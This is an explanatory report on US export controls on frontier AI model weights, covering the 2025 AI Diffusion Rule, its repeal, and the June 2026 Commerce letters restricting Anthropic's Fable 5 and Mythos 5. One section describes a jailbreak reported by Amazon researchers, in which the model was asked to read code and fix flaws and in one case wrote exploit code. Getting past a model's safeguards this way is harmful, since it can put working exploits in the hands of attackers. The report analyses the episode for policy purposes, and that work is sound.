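# Export controls on frontier AI model weights and the incentive to steal them

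## Model weights and how export controls work

Export controls on AI model weights require a company to get a government licence before it sends the trained parameters of an advanced AI model to another country. The United States introduced such a control in January 2025, declined to enforce it, and removed it in November 2026. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law against a single company, Anthropic, to limit who could use two of its models. The controls were meant to keep the most capable American models away from rival states, especially China. However, a state that cannot obtain a model lawfully may have a stronger incentive to steal one.

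### What a weights file is

A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers to predict the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them little by little, over an enormous quantity of example text, until the predictions become good. The developer ends up with a large file of weights and a comparatively small amount of code, the architecture, that specifies how the model uses them in its calculations. The 2025 export control covered the weights but not necessarily the architecture or the surrounding code, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

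*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems, puts the cost of training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. Copying the trained model's weights costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would be a one-terabyte file. It would fit on an ordinary portable drive, and the copy would perform exactly as the original does. Unlike someone who steals a jet engine, who would face a hard reverse-engineering problem to build another, someone who steals a weights file can simply copy it again.

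A state short of AI chips, or of engineers who can run the model, gains much less from stealing the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, assumes that a competitor with the file could serve the model to customers at negligible marginal cost. Copying the file does cost almost nothing, but the assumption understates the cost of serving the model. The weights normally have to be loaded into the fast memory of AI chips before the model can answer anything. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory, so a one-terabyte model would need eight chips for the weights alone, and a service with many users needs a data centre. The holder also needs software that splits the calculation between chips and queues the requests, and engineers who can get an unfamiliar model working without help from the people who built it.

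Model weights are hard to guard because of how companies use them. *CloakLM* describes training as mostly happening on purpose-built clusters under tight control. Running the finished model for customers, however, spreads copies across rented chips, shared data centres and several regions. The same file may stay in use, unchanged, for millions of requests.

### Weights, access and training knowledge

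Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights private and sell use of the model on their own or a cloud provider's computers. A foreign state interested in one of these closed-weight models might want the weights, access to the running model, or the knowledge of how to train one. These three goals are easy to confuse, and much of the argument about theft depends on distinguishing them.

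Anyone who has a model's weights can modify the model and run it unobserved, and nobody else can switch it off. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights or close to them, so *AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary with the weights could remove these safeguards and share an unrestricted version.

Access to a model gives a state less control than holding its weights, because the developer can log questions, refuse some of them and close the account. For many purposes, though, access may be all a state needs. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers about weapons. For at least one category of weapon, every model gave information that US arms-export rules would probably control. The testers asked directly and did not try to get around the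 safeguards. They built nothing from the answers, and the test did not establish how often models give out such information or how accurate it is.

Access also makes distillation possible, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The distiller ends up with its own weights for a model that imitates the original.

Training knowledge includes which data to choose, in what order to train, what went wrong in earlier runs and how to keep thousands of chips working together for months. It is held in staff members' memories, internal documents and code. Very little of it can be recovered from the weights, which record the outcome of training but not the steps. A state that has the weights but lacks this knowledge has a single model that will become outdated, whereas with the knowledge and enough chips it could train a newer one.

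### From item to licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. It does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises.

An exporter first determines whether an item is subject to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* applies the EAR to everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. It also covers foreign-made goods if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of their value (25 per cent for most destinations, 10 per cent for a few embargoed ones, and no minimum for certain items). Finally, it covers some foreign products made directly with American technology, or in plants that depend on it. The 2025 control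 used a version of this last rule to claim jurisdiction over weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US rules.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. The regulations contain an explicit warning about this, and most American goods are exported without a licence.

The controls also depend on what the exporter does with the item. If a developer in California sends a weights file to a company in Toronto, that is an export. If the Toronto company forwards the file to London, that is a reexport. If the London recipient gives it to another British firm or puts it to a new use, that is an in-country transfer. If the developer reveals the file to a Brazilian engineer in San Francisco, that is a deemed export to Brazil, even though the file has not moved. Deemed exports concern only technology and source code, the human-readable form of a program. *Technology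 Definitions*, from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), reproduces the EAR definition of technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, in tangible or intangible form, including conversation.

Knowledge of how to train a model fits that definition well. Weights fit it less well, since a computer runs them and a person can learn little by reading them. BIS still classed them as technology in 2025, when it created a control-list entry for them, ECCN 4E091, in which the E denotes technology.

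Remote access is the hardest case to fit within export controls. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS held that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and companies relied on those opinions widely, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). BIS reasoned the same way about rented computing power, advising in guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, departed from the position on software in the June 2026 letters to Anthropic, and BIS departed from its position on computing power in the November 2026 rule on rented chips. Both law firms question whether the statute allows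 these changes.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN) and its own reasons for control. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and most of them need no licence unless they are going to an embargoed country or a barred recipient, or are intended for a forbidden use. BIS can also inform an individual company by letter, known as an is-informed letter, that it needs a licence for specified exports. Licence exceptions let an exporter proceed without applying for a licence if it meets certain conditions.

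Officials judge license applications under a published review policy. Under a presumption of approval, they start out inclined to grant the license, while a presumption of denial means they will refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. A presumption of denial is not a ban, but a buyer planning a purchase may not notice the difference. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. The policy for an item can change while the item stays on the control list. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain AI chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

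All these duties apply to someone who has an item and decides to send it. In a passage Just Security quotes, the EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States".

### One file, four events

Consider a single closed weights file in the hands of an American developer.

The developer first copies the model's weights to its own data centre in Norway. Sending the file out of the United States is an export, even if the developer owns the building and no Norwegian ever opens the file. However, under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the owner encrypts it end to end, to a federal standard or an equally effective one, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms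 embargo. This exception suits a backup, but a data centre that serves the model to customers has to decrypt the weights somewhere, and the exception does not apply if an outside operator holds the keys.

Next, an Indian researcher joins the California office and starts work on the model. Releasing technology to her is a deemed export to India, the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residency. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, the rule would not apply if she were a US permanent resident or a protected individual. Such cases are common because foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the American AI workforce in key technical fields. What counts as a release is less clear. When the Bureau (2016) rewrote its definitions, it stated that the technology must actually be revealed to the person and that potential access is not enough. It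 had drawings, equipment and databases in mind. Copying the weights to her own machine would presumably count. Typing questions to the model would presumably not have counted before June 2026, when the first letter to Anthropic covered the company's foreign staff.

If a developer posts its model weights on a public website for anyone to pass on, they become published technology, which is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A laboratory in Beijing can then download them without a licence. Controlling information that is already everywhere would be futile, as Just Security puts it, and would restrict legitimate research and public debate, which is close to a constitutional concern. The exclusion applies only if the public may redistribute the material without restriction, so a model that people can download under tight licence terms might not qualify. The Bureau of Industry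 and Security (BIS) has also made exceptions to the exclusion, so the EAR still covers some published encryption software and computer files that are ready to make a firearm frame or receiver on an automated machine. Officials could in principle write a similar exception for weights, but the 2025 control expressly left published weights alone.

Suppose an intruder working for a foreign intelligence service breaks into the developer's network and copies the closed weights file. On paper, export law covers this too. Since 2016, causing a release of technology, with a password or by any other means, has required the same authorisation as exporting it to the same recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a database hack, explaining that the hacker causes the release and the unwitting victim does not. The hacker need not know that the material is controlled. The victim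 becomes liable if, for instance, it conspired with the hacker or put the technology in the database knowing that he would take it. An employee who sells a password, knowing that the buyer will use it to extract controlled technology without a licence, is in the same legal position as one who hands over the technology.

Export licensing works on parties that have something to lose if they defy the US government. A company with American offices, customers and executives will ask before it ships, and it will refuse a buyer if BIS tells it to. An intruder never applies for a licence, so BIS has no chance to refuse one. The added offence of exporting without a licence seems unlikely to deter an intelligence service that has already decided to steal the weights. There may not even be an export offence, because an intruder needs authorisation only where a lawful exporter would. Now that the weights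 entry is gone from the control list, whether authorisation is needed depends on other provisions, such as the restrictions on military-intelligence users in China and Russia.

Under the 2016 rule, an honest developer whose model weights are stolen is also not liable for their release. Just Security argues that a developer could be liable when a user tricks its public model into producing controlled information, because civil liability for export violations is strict and being tricked does not automatically excuse the company. That case differs from theft because the developer chose to give the user access. The threat of export penalties therefore adds little to a developer's existing reasons to secure its weights.

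Export rules can require better security when they attach conditions to an export. The 2025 rule (AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025) allowed companies from a list of favoured countries to receive controlled weights at sites in certain other countries without a licence if the storage facility met set security guidelines. This condition did not apply to a developer that kept its weights in the United States and released them to no foreign person, because it was not exporting them.

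## How US export controls reached weights, models and access

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of its text concerned chips, but it also created a new list entry, ECCN 4E091, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), justified the rule by citing the harm that malicious actors could do with more capable models, from biological weapons to mass surveillance.

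### The 2025 control on weights

The entry applied to a closed model if its developer had used at least 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications) to train it. A cluster of 30,000 chips that each averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in large training runs, would reach the threshold in about 96 days. Later training counted towards the total, so a developer could not avoid the control by stopping early and calling the rest fine-tuning. BIS believed at the time that no existing model met the test, as Mondaq reports, but it expected the best models to meet it soon.

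BIS did not control published weights or the weights of any closed model weaker than the best published one. To apply the second exclusion, a developer first had to identify the most capable published model, judged on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and then estimate how many operations it takes to train a model that capable. If its own model had taken fewer operations to train, the entry did not cover it, and a developer in doubt could ask BIS to confirm this. The exclusion makes sense because a Chinese laboratory gains little from a closed American model if it can download a better one. But it also meant that whenever a company anywhere published stronger weights, some closed models would drop out of the control without BIS doing anything.

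Many companies download published weights, train them further on their own data and keep the resulting model private. The entry also excluded such a model if the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher.

The rule required a licence to export controlled weights to any country, including Britain and Canada. BIS would have presumed denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered outside the United States and 18 favoured places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland were not on the list. The rule restricted weights more tightly than chips for these countries. BIS would have presumed approval for chip sales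 to them until each country reached a quota, but denial for any transfer of controlled weights to their companies.

Companies from the favoured places rarely needed to apply for a licence. An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let them receive controlled weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. An American cloud company could therefore have run a controlled model in a data centre in Mumbai, although an Indian company in the same city could not have received the weights. The Indian company could still have bought access to the model, because the rule did not cover remote use. BIS also waived the deemed-export licence for permanent regular employees of companies from the favoured places, so American developers did not have to apply for each foreign engineer on their permanent staff.

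As a security condition, the exception required the recipient to store the weights in a facility that followed three paragraphs of BIS's guidelines for approved data centres, even if BIS had not approved that facility. Mondaq's summary applies the condition only to sites outside the favoured countries, but the rule's text, in the copy kept by AGORA, reads more broadly. It authorises transfers of weights only through the paragraph that contains the storage condition, so a British company keeping the weights in London would apparently have had to meet it too.

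The rule also reached weights that no American had trained. BIS treated a model as a product of the data centre that trained it. If a data centre outside the United States ran on advanced chips subject to the EAR, any weights above the threshold that it produced fell under American jurisdiction wherever they went, and so did weights that someone fine-tuned or compressed there. A French company that trained a large closed model in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send it to a customer in Brazil.

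BIS added a "red flag" to its compliance guidance for cases where a customer from outside the favoured places rented computing power from a cloud company to train a model above the threshold. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If the customer exported it without a licence, BIS might hold that the company had aided the violation.

### Two models under the test

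Suppose an American company trains a model from scratch with 5 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold, and does not publish the weights. Whether 4E091 covers them then depends on whether the company used more operations than it takes to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one. Say that takes 2 × 10^26 operations, so 4E091 covers the weights. The company can send them to a British bank with a suitably secure data centre under the exception. It needs a licence to send them to an Indian bank, and BIS will probably refuse. A year later, a Chinese laboratory publishes the weights of a model whose level of ability takes 6 × 10^26 operations to reach. 4E091 no longer covers the American company's weights, so the company can send them to the Indian bank without a licence.

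Suppose a medical software company downloads an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, trains it on patient records with another 3 × 10^25, and keeps the result private. The total is far above the threshold, but the entry does not cover the model because the extra training is within the allowance. The allowance is the larger of 10^25 operations and 10 per cent of the original training, which here is 4 × 10^25. If the company had used 6 × 10^25 extra operations, it would have needed a licence to export its modified model, unless a better open-weight model had appeared in the meantime.

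Both results depend on the number of operations used to train a model, which is an imperfect measure of what the model can do. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have fallen outside the entry even if it were as capable as a model the entry covered.

### Non-enforcement and repeal

On 13 May 2025 BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, which in its view had "stifled American innovation". It issued only a press release and an instruction not to enforce the rule. The National Law Review pointed out in July 2026 that BIS had published nothing in the Federal Register to amend or remove the text, so ECCN 4E091, the worldwide licence requirement and the rule on foreign-trained weights were all still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded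 in May 2026 that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress. The Commerce Department conceded that the Diffusion Rule was still on the books by promising, in its regulatory plan, a new rule that "will formally rescind" it.

BIS released that new rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on publication four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule mainly covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. But it also removed ECCN 4E091, along with the rule on foreign-trained weights and the licence exception for favoured countries, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The weights control was law for 22 months, and for the last 18 BIS had said it would not enforce it.

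Some accounts, including National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, wrongly date the rescission to May 2025. The error affects the Harvard essay's argument that Commerce probably could not have used a list entry against Anthropic in June 2026 because BIS had rescinded the only suitable one. The entry was still formally in force, and BIS could have resumed enforcing it without notice. But it would have been of little use, because it covered weights and the customers whom Commerce cut off in June had never received any.

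### The June 2026 letters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after a presidential executive order on voluntary government testing of frontier models. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had filters that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, who used it to find and fix software flaws.

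On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before it exported, reexported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026, quoting Bloomberg). Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement applied to a Canadian in San Francisco, even one who worked for Anthropic, as well as to a Canadian in Toronto.

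The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running. Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process. It argued that this order did not meet that description, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop the public release of new frontier models.

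In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 when the recipient was an organisation listed in an annex, a foreign employee of one of those organisations, or a foreign employee of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable did not change. Fable, the public version with stronger safeguards, therefore remained under tighter control for a few more days.

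Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained an extra filter. In over 99 per cent of cases it blocked the technique that had worried officials, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Mythos returned to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic kept discussing wider access with the government.

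OpenAI accepted similar limits, though there was no public sign of an export order. The government had asked it to restrict its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Foreign governments noticed how quickly this had happened. At the G7 summit that month, French President Macron warned Trump and the heads of both companies that US power to "turn off the switch" overnight would harm the economies building on American AI, as well as the two AI companies.

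### What prompted the first letter

Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no details of the national security concern. The best-supported explanation is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one for Fable, and their report reached the government. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, then claimed in a post that the administration had raised the problem with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that Amodei had called it minor and refused to fix it. The post appears in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

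Anthropic agrees that a jailbreak report prompted the order but disputes how much the jailbreak mattered. By its account, the technique was essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it holds, cutting off Fable because of this jailbreak denied China almost nothing that it could not already get at home.

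Albergotti also reported that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. His only source for this was anonymous and could not say which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. The suspected access and a jailbreak that foreign spies could use would fit the letter's legal basis equally well, since it concerned diversion to foreign military intelligence.

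When members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in July, he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He told them the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He attributed that evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers from the center later tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

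None of these accounts involves anyone taking the weights. Officials were worried about what people could do by using the model, or possibly distilling it, and a licence requirement on Anthropic could at least affect both.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, separates two theories of when a government should control a model. The first is to control a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools, and the second is to control any model with a dangerous ability, even if other tools already provide it. The 2025 rule followed the first theory, since it exempted any closed model that the best open one had overtaken. The June order looks much closer to the second. Hoefer sees merit in the second theory because a government cannot recall a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting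 too late. The second theory is also much easier to administer, because officials need not know what every other model can do.

### Whether access is an export

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, a section of ECRA, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* believed Commerce had never used it before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

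Neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 covers particular users in particular countries, but Commerce applied it to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. Other departments had not reviewed the decision either. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler testified that a letter to a single company does not need their formal approval. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, called the order a "significant new application" of export law that raised questions for the whole AI industry.

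Both powers also depend on an export taking place, and it is not obvious that Anthropic exports anything when a customer in Toronto types a question and reads the answer. BIS's opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 on remote use of software imply that it does not, and they were still on the agency's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

The Harvard essay reaches the same conclusion for people inside the United States. Under BIS's 2016 definition, a release has to reveal the technology, and someone who uses Fable never sees the weights, architecture or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can distil the model by collecting enough of its answers, so access gradually gives away the technology. The essay answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the finished program that a computer runs. Programmers can sometimes do this, slowly and with difficulty, yet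 BIS leaves object code out of its definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

The essay's argument is persuasive for ordinary users, though the comparison is not exact. Someone who receives object code at least has the whole program to work on, which makes the exclusion look generous and helps the essay's case. But distilling a model may now be much more practical than reconstructing source code ever was, and a court might take that into account. Anthropic has repeatedly complained that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities this way.

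Commerce might instead have argued that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whose argument the Harvard essay discusses, has suggested that an answer could qualify if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. Release would be easy to show, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Mayer Brown finds the same gap in treating the model itself as technology, because the letter names no other item that the model is needed to develop, produce or use.

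Commerce had a much better case where Anthropic's foreign engineers worked directly on the weights, and the Harvard essay accepts that such access is probably a release. So Commerce may well have had the power to control the file and the people who handled it, but not the far larger number of people who only used the model.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would settle part of the question by amending ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS does not yet have this power. The inference is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already holds. But WilmerHale reports that BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the bill, which strengthens the inference.

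One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable overnight. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that it sought a judgment setting the order aside and a preliminary injunction to stop enforcement in the meantime. Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from restriction under a separate sanctions law.

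### The law in December 2026

ECCN 4E091 is gone, but American weights are still subject to the EAR. Without a specific entry, they would normally count as EAR99, which seldom requires a licence outside embargoed countries. The US has an arms embargo on China but not a general trade embargo. An American developer could therefore apparently send frontier weights to a civilian company in Shanghai without a licence, as long as the developer had no reason to expect a forbidden use and BIS had not blacklisted the company. Under the 2025 rule, BIS would have reviewed a licence application for that transfer with a presumption of denial. No leading closed developer seems likely to attempt such a transfer, and Anthropic does not even let customers in China use its models.

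Closed weights that a foreign company trains abroad are mostly no longer under American jurisdiction, because the rule that covered them was removed along with the list entry. BIS can still influence what happens to some of these weights through its controls on chip sales. When it relaxed its policy on selling H200-class chips to China in January 2026, it required cloud companies receiving the chips to promise not to transfer weights trained on them.

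The November 2026 rule also works through chips. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. According to Holland & Knight, BIS interprets this requirement to cover data centres whose non-Chinese customers train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them. A Singapore company that rented enough chips to run a model for a client in Shanghai could therefore bring the data centre it rents from within the rule, even though the rule does not control the model itself.

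BIS also still has the powers it used in June. It can write to a single company under the military-intelligence provision, or rely on the ECRA power over emerging technology. Mayer Brown suggests a more open method, in which BIS would publish technical criteria in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer knew what was controlled. BIS had not done so by July, when Kessler told Congress that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The November rule added another power to notify companies by letter, but it covers chips and related items.

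The licence requirement for Mythos 5 appears to have ended on 30 June along with the one for Fable. Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted both, and news reports repeated it. In mid-July, however, S&P Global called the reversal partial, and the National Law Review reported that month that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions. These accounts are compatible if the remaining limits came from Anthropic's arrangement with the government rather than a licence requirement. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes the 26 June letter, in which Lutnick recorded a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He also kept the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. By late July Commerce had published nothing about the episode in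 the Federal Register, so outsiders could not check the terms on which it ended.

No court has ruled on any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims once it regained access to Fable. The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

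## What it means to treat weights as national security infrastructure

No published federal statute, executive order or regulation in force in December 2026 appears to designate model weights by name as national security infrastructure. Several measures have come close but were narrower. ECCN 4E091 listed weights only as an item that needed an export licence, and BIS has now removed that entry. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report who held the weights and how they protected them, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it is a state safety law.

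People who want weights treated as national security infrastructure may have different actions in mind. The government could list weights for export control, or designate AI as critical infrastructure and make a federal agency responsible for the sector. It could classify the weights, or attach conditions to its contracts or to a review before release. Officials could also simply declare frontier AI a strategic asset. These actions differ in whether they would cut off foreign buyers and whether they would require anyone to guard the weights.

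| Act | Who is bound | Lawful foreign access | Security duties | Help from intelligence agencies | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control listing | Anyone who sends or reveals the item | The file needs a licence; remote use stays open unless the rule covers it | Only as a condition of an export | Not required | The published criteria |
| Critical infrastructure | Mainly federal agencies; most company participation is voluntary | Continues | None automatically | Threat information, but no duty to defend a company | That the sector matters, but not which assets are on the secret list |
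| Classification | Holders of the secret; for Restricted Data, potentially anyone | Ends, except under government agreements | Extensive and compulsory | Security agencies inspect and advise | Little, if the secret holds |
| Contract or review conditions | Companies that agree to them | May be delayed | Whatever the agreement contains | The NSA tests models but need not protect them | Little, if the terms are confidential |
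| Political statement | Nobody outside government | Continues | None | Not required | What the government values |

### Export listing

Putting an item on the export control list imposes no security duties on a developer that exports nothing, but it can affect foreign investment in that developer. Many listed items count as "critical technologies" under investment law, so a foreign investor buying into the company that makes them may have to notify the committee that reviews such deals.

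BIS publishes its list entries, so rivals can read the criteria but cannot tell from an entry which models meet them. A letter to a single company reveals more once it becomes public, as the June 2026 letters to Anthropic did, because it names the models that worry officials.

### Critical infrastructure

A 2001 statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would debilitate security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates 16 designated sectors, each with a lead agency, through mostly voluntary partnerships (Congressional Research Service, *Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

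AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors designated by the US government. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges the president to add it and counts model weights among the sector's assets. Data centres have no designation of their own either. As a result, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on them.

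The risk of an outage is a good reason for designation. Hospitals, banks and government offices increasingly depend on a handful of models, so one failure could spread widely. But theft fits the statutory definition badly, because a thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, and the developer's customers may notice nothing.

The Department of Homeland Security's list of top assets is also biased towards disruption. Congress required the list in 2007, after an earlier database had grown to 77,069 entries, including petting zoos. From 2009, officials judged nominations by likely deaths, economic loss, the length of any mass evacuation and harm to national security. Stolen weights would count mainly under the last criterion. The list held 1,404 assets in May 2021. Because it is classified, adding a data centre to it would not in itself reveal the site to foreign spies.

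Designation would give a developer free incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Designation alone would not require the developer to improve its security. Americans for Responsible Innovation is separately asking Congress to authorize security baselines, which would be unnecessary if designation already provided that authority.

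In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) suggests that CISA, as lead agency for information technology, might be able to impose cybersecurity directives on AI companies. The Transportation Security Administration has done this with pipelines and railways. The comparison is doubtful because Congress expressly authorized the transport agency to issue security directives to private operators, while CISA's binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies.

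The government may not need a new critical infrastructure sector to cover AI companies. A former homeland security official told CyberScoop that CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors under ANCHOR-CI, a programme that began in July 2026. CISA's acting director also wants to concentrate on the "crown jewels" that adversaries are most likely to target, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. That approach would suit a store of frontier weights better than the sector system does. However, Alger (2026) reported in September, in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, that CISA was rolling back services after budget cuts.

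### Classification and Restricted Data

Classification is the only one of these acts that would both end ordinary foreign access and impose heavy security duties. People need a clearance and a work-related reason to see classified information, and clearances normally go only to US citizens. A company that holds such information must have a cleared facility, use approved storage and undergo government inspections. A laboratory whose main model became classified would lose many of the foreign staff who work on it and could not sell the model to the public.

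Officials cannot classify a private company's weights at will. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Weights that a company trained with its own money would not normally qualify, but a version could if the Pentagon commissioned it or a contractor trained it further on classified documents. A commercial model might then have a classified derivative.

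The Atomic Energy Act goes further, restricting certain information as soon as someone creates it, even a private citizen without government money. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act's category of Restricted Data covers data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or removed it from the category. In 1979, the government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

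Restricted Data covers nuclear subject matter, so a general-purpose model's weights do not qualify merely because the model is powerful. At most, the category might apply to a model that had learned enough to produce a working weapon design. Treating all frontier weights as born secret would take a new act of Congress, and courts would probably have to decide how far the act could restrict publication.

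### Review under the June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", a designation that makes no mention of model weights.

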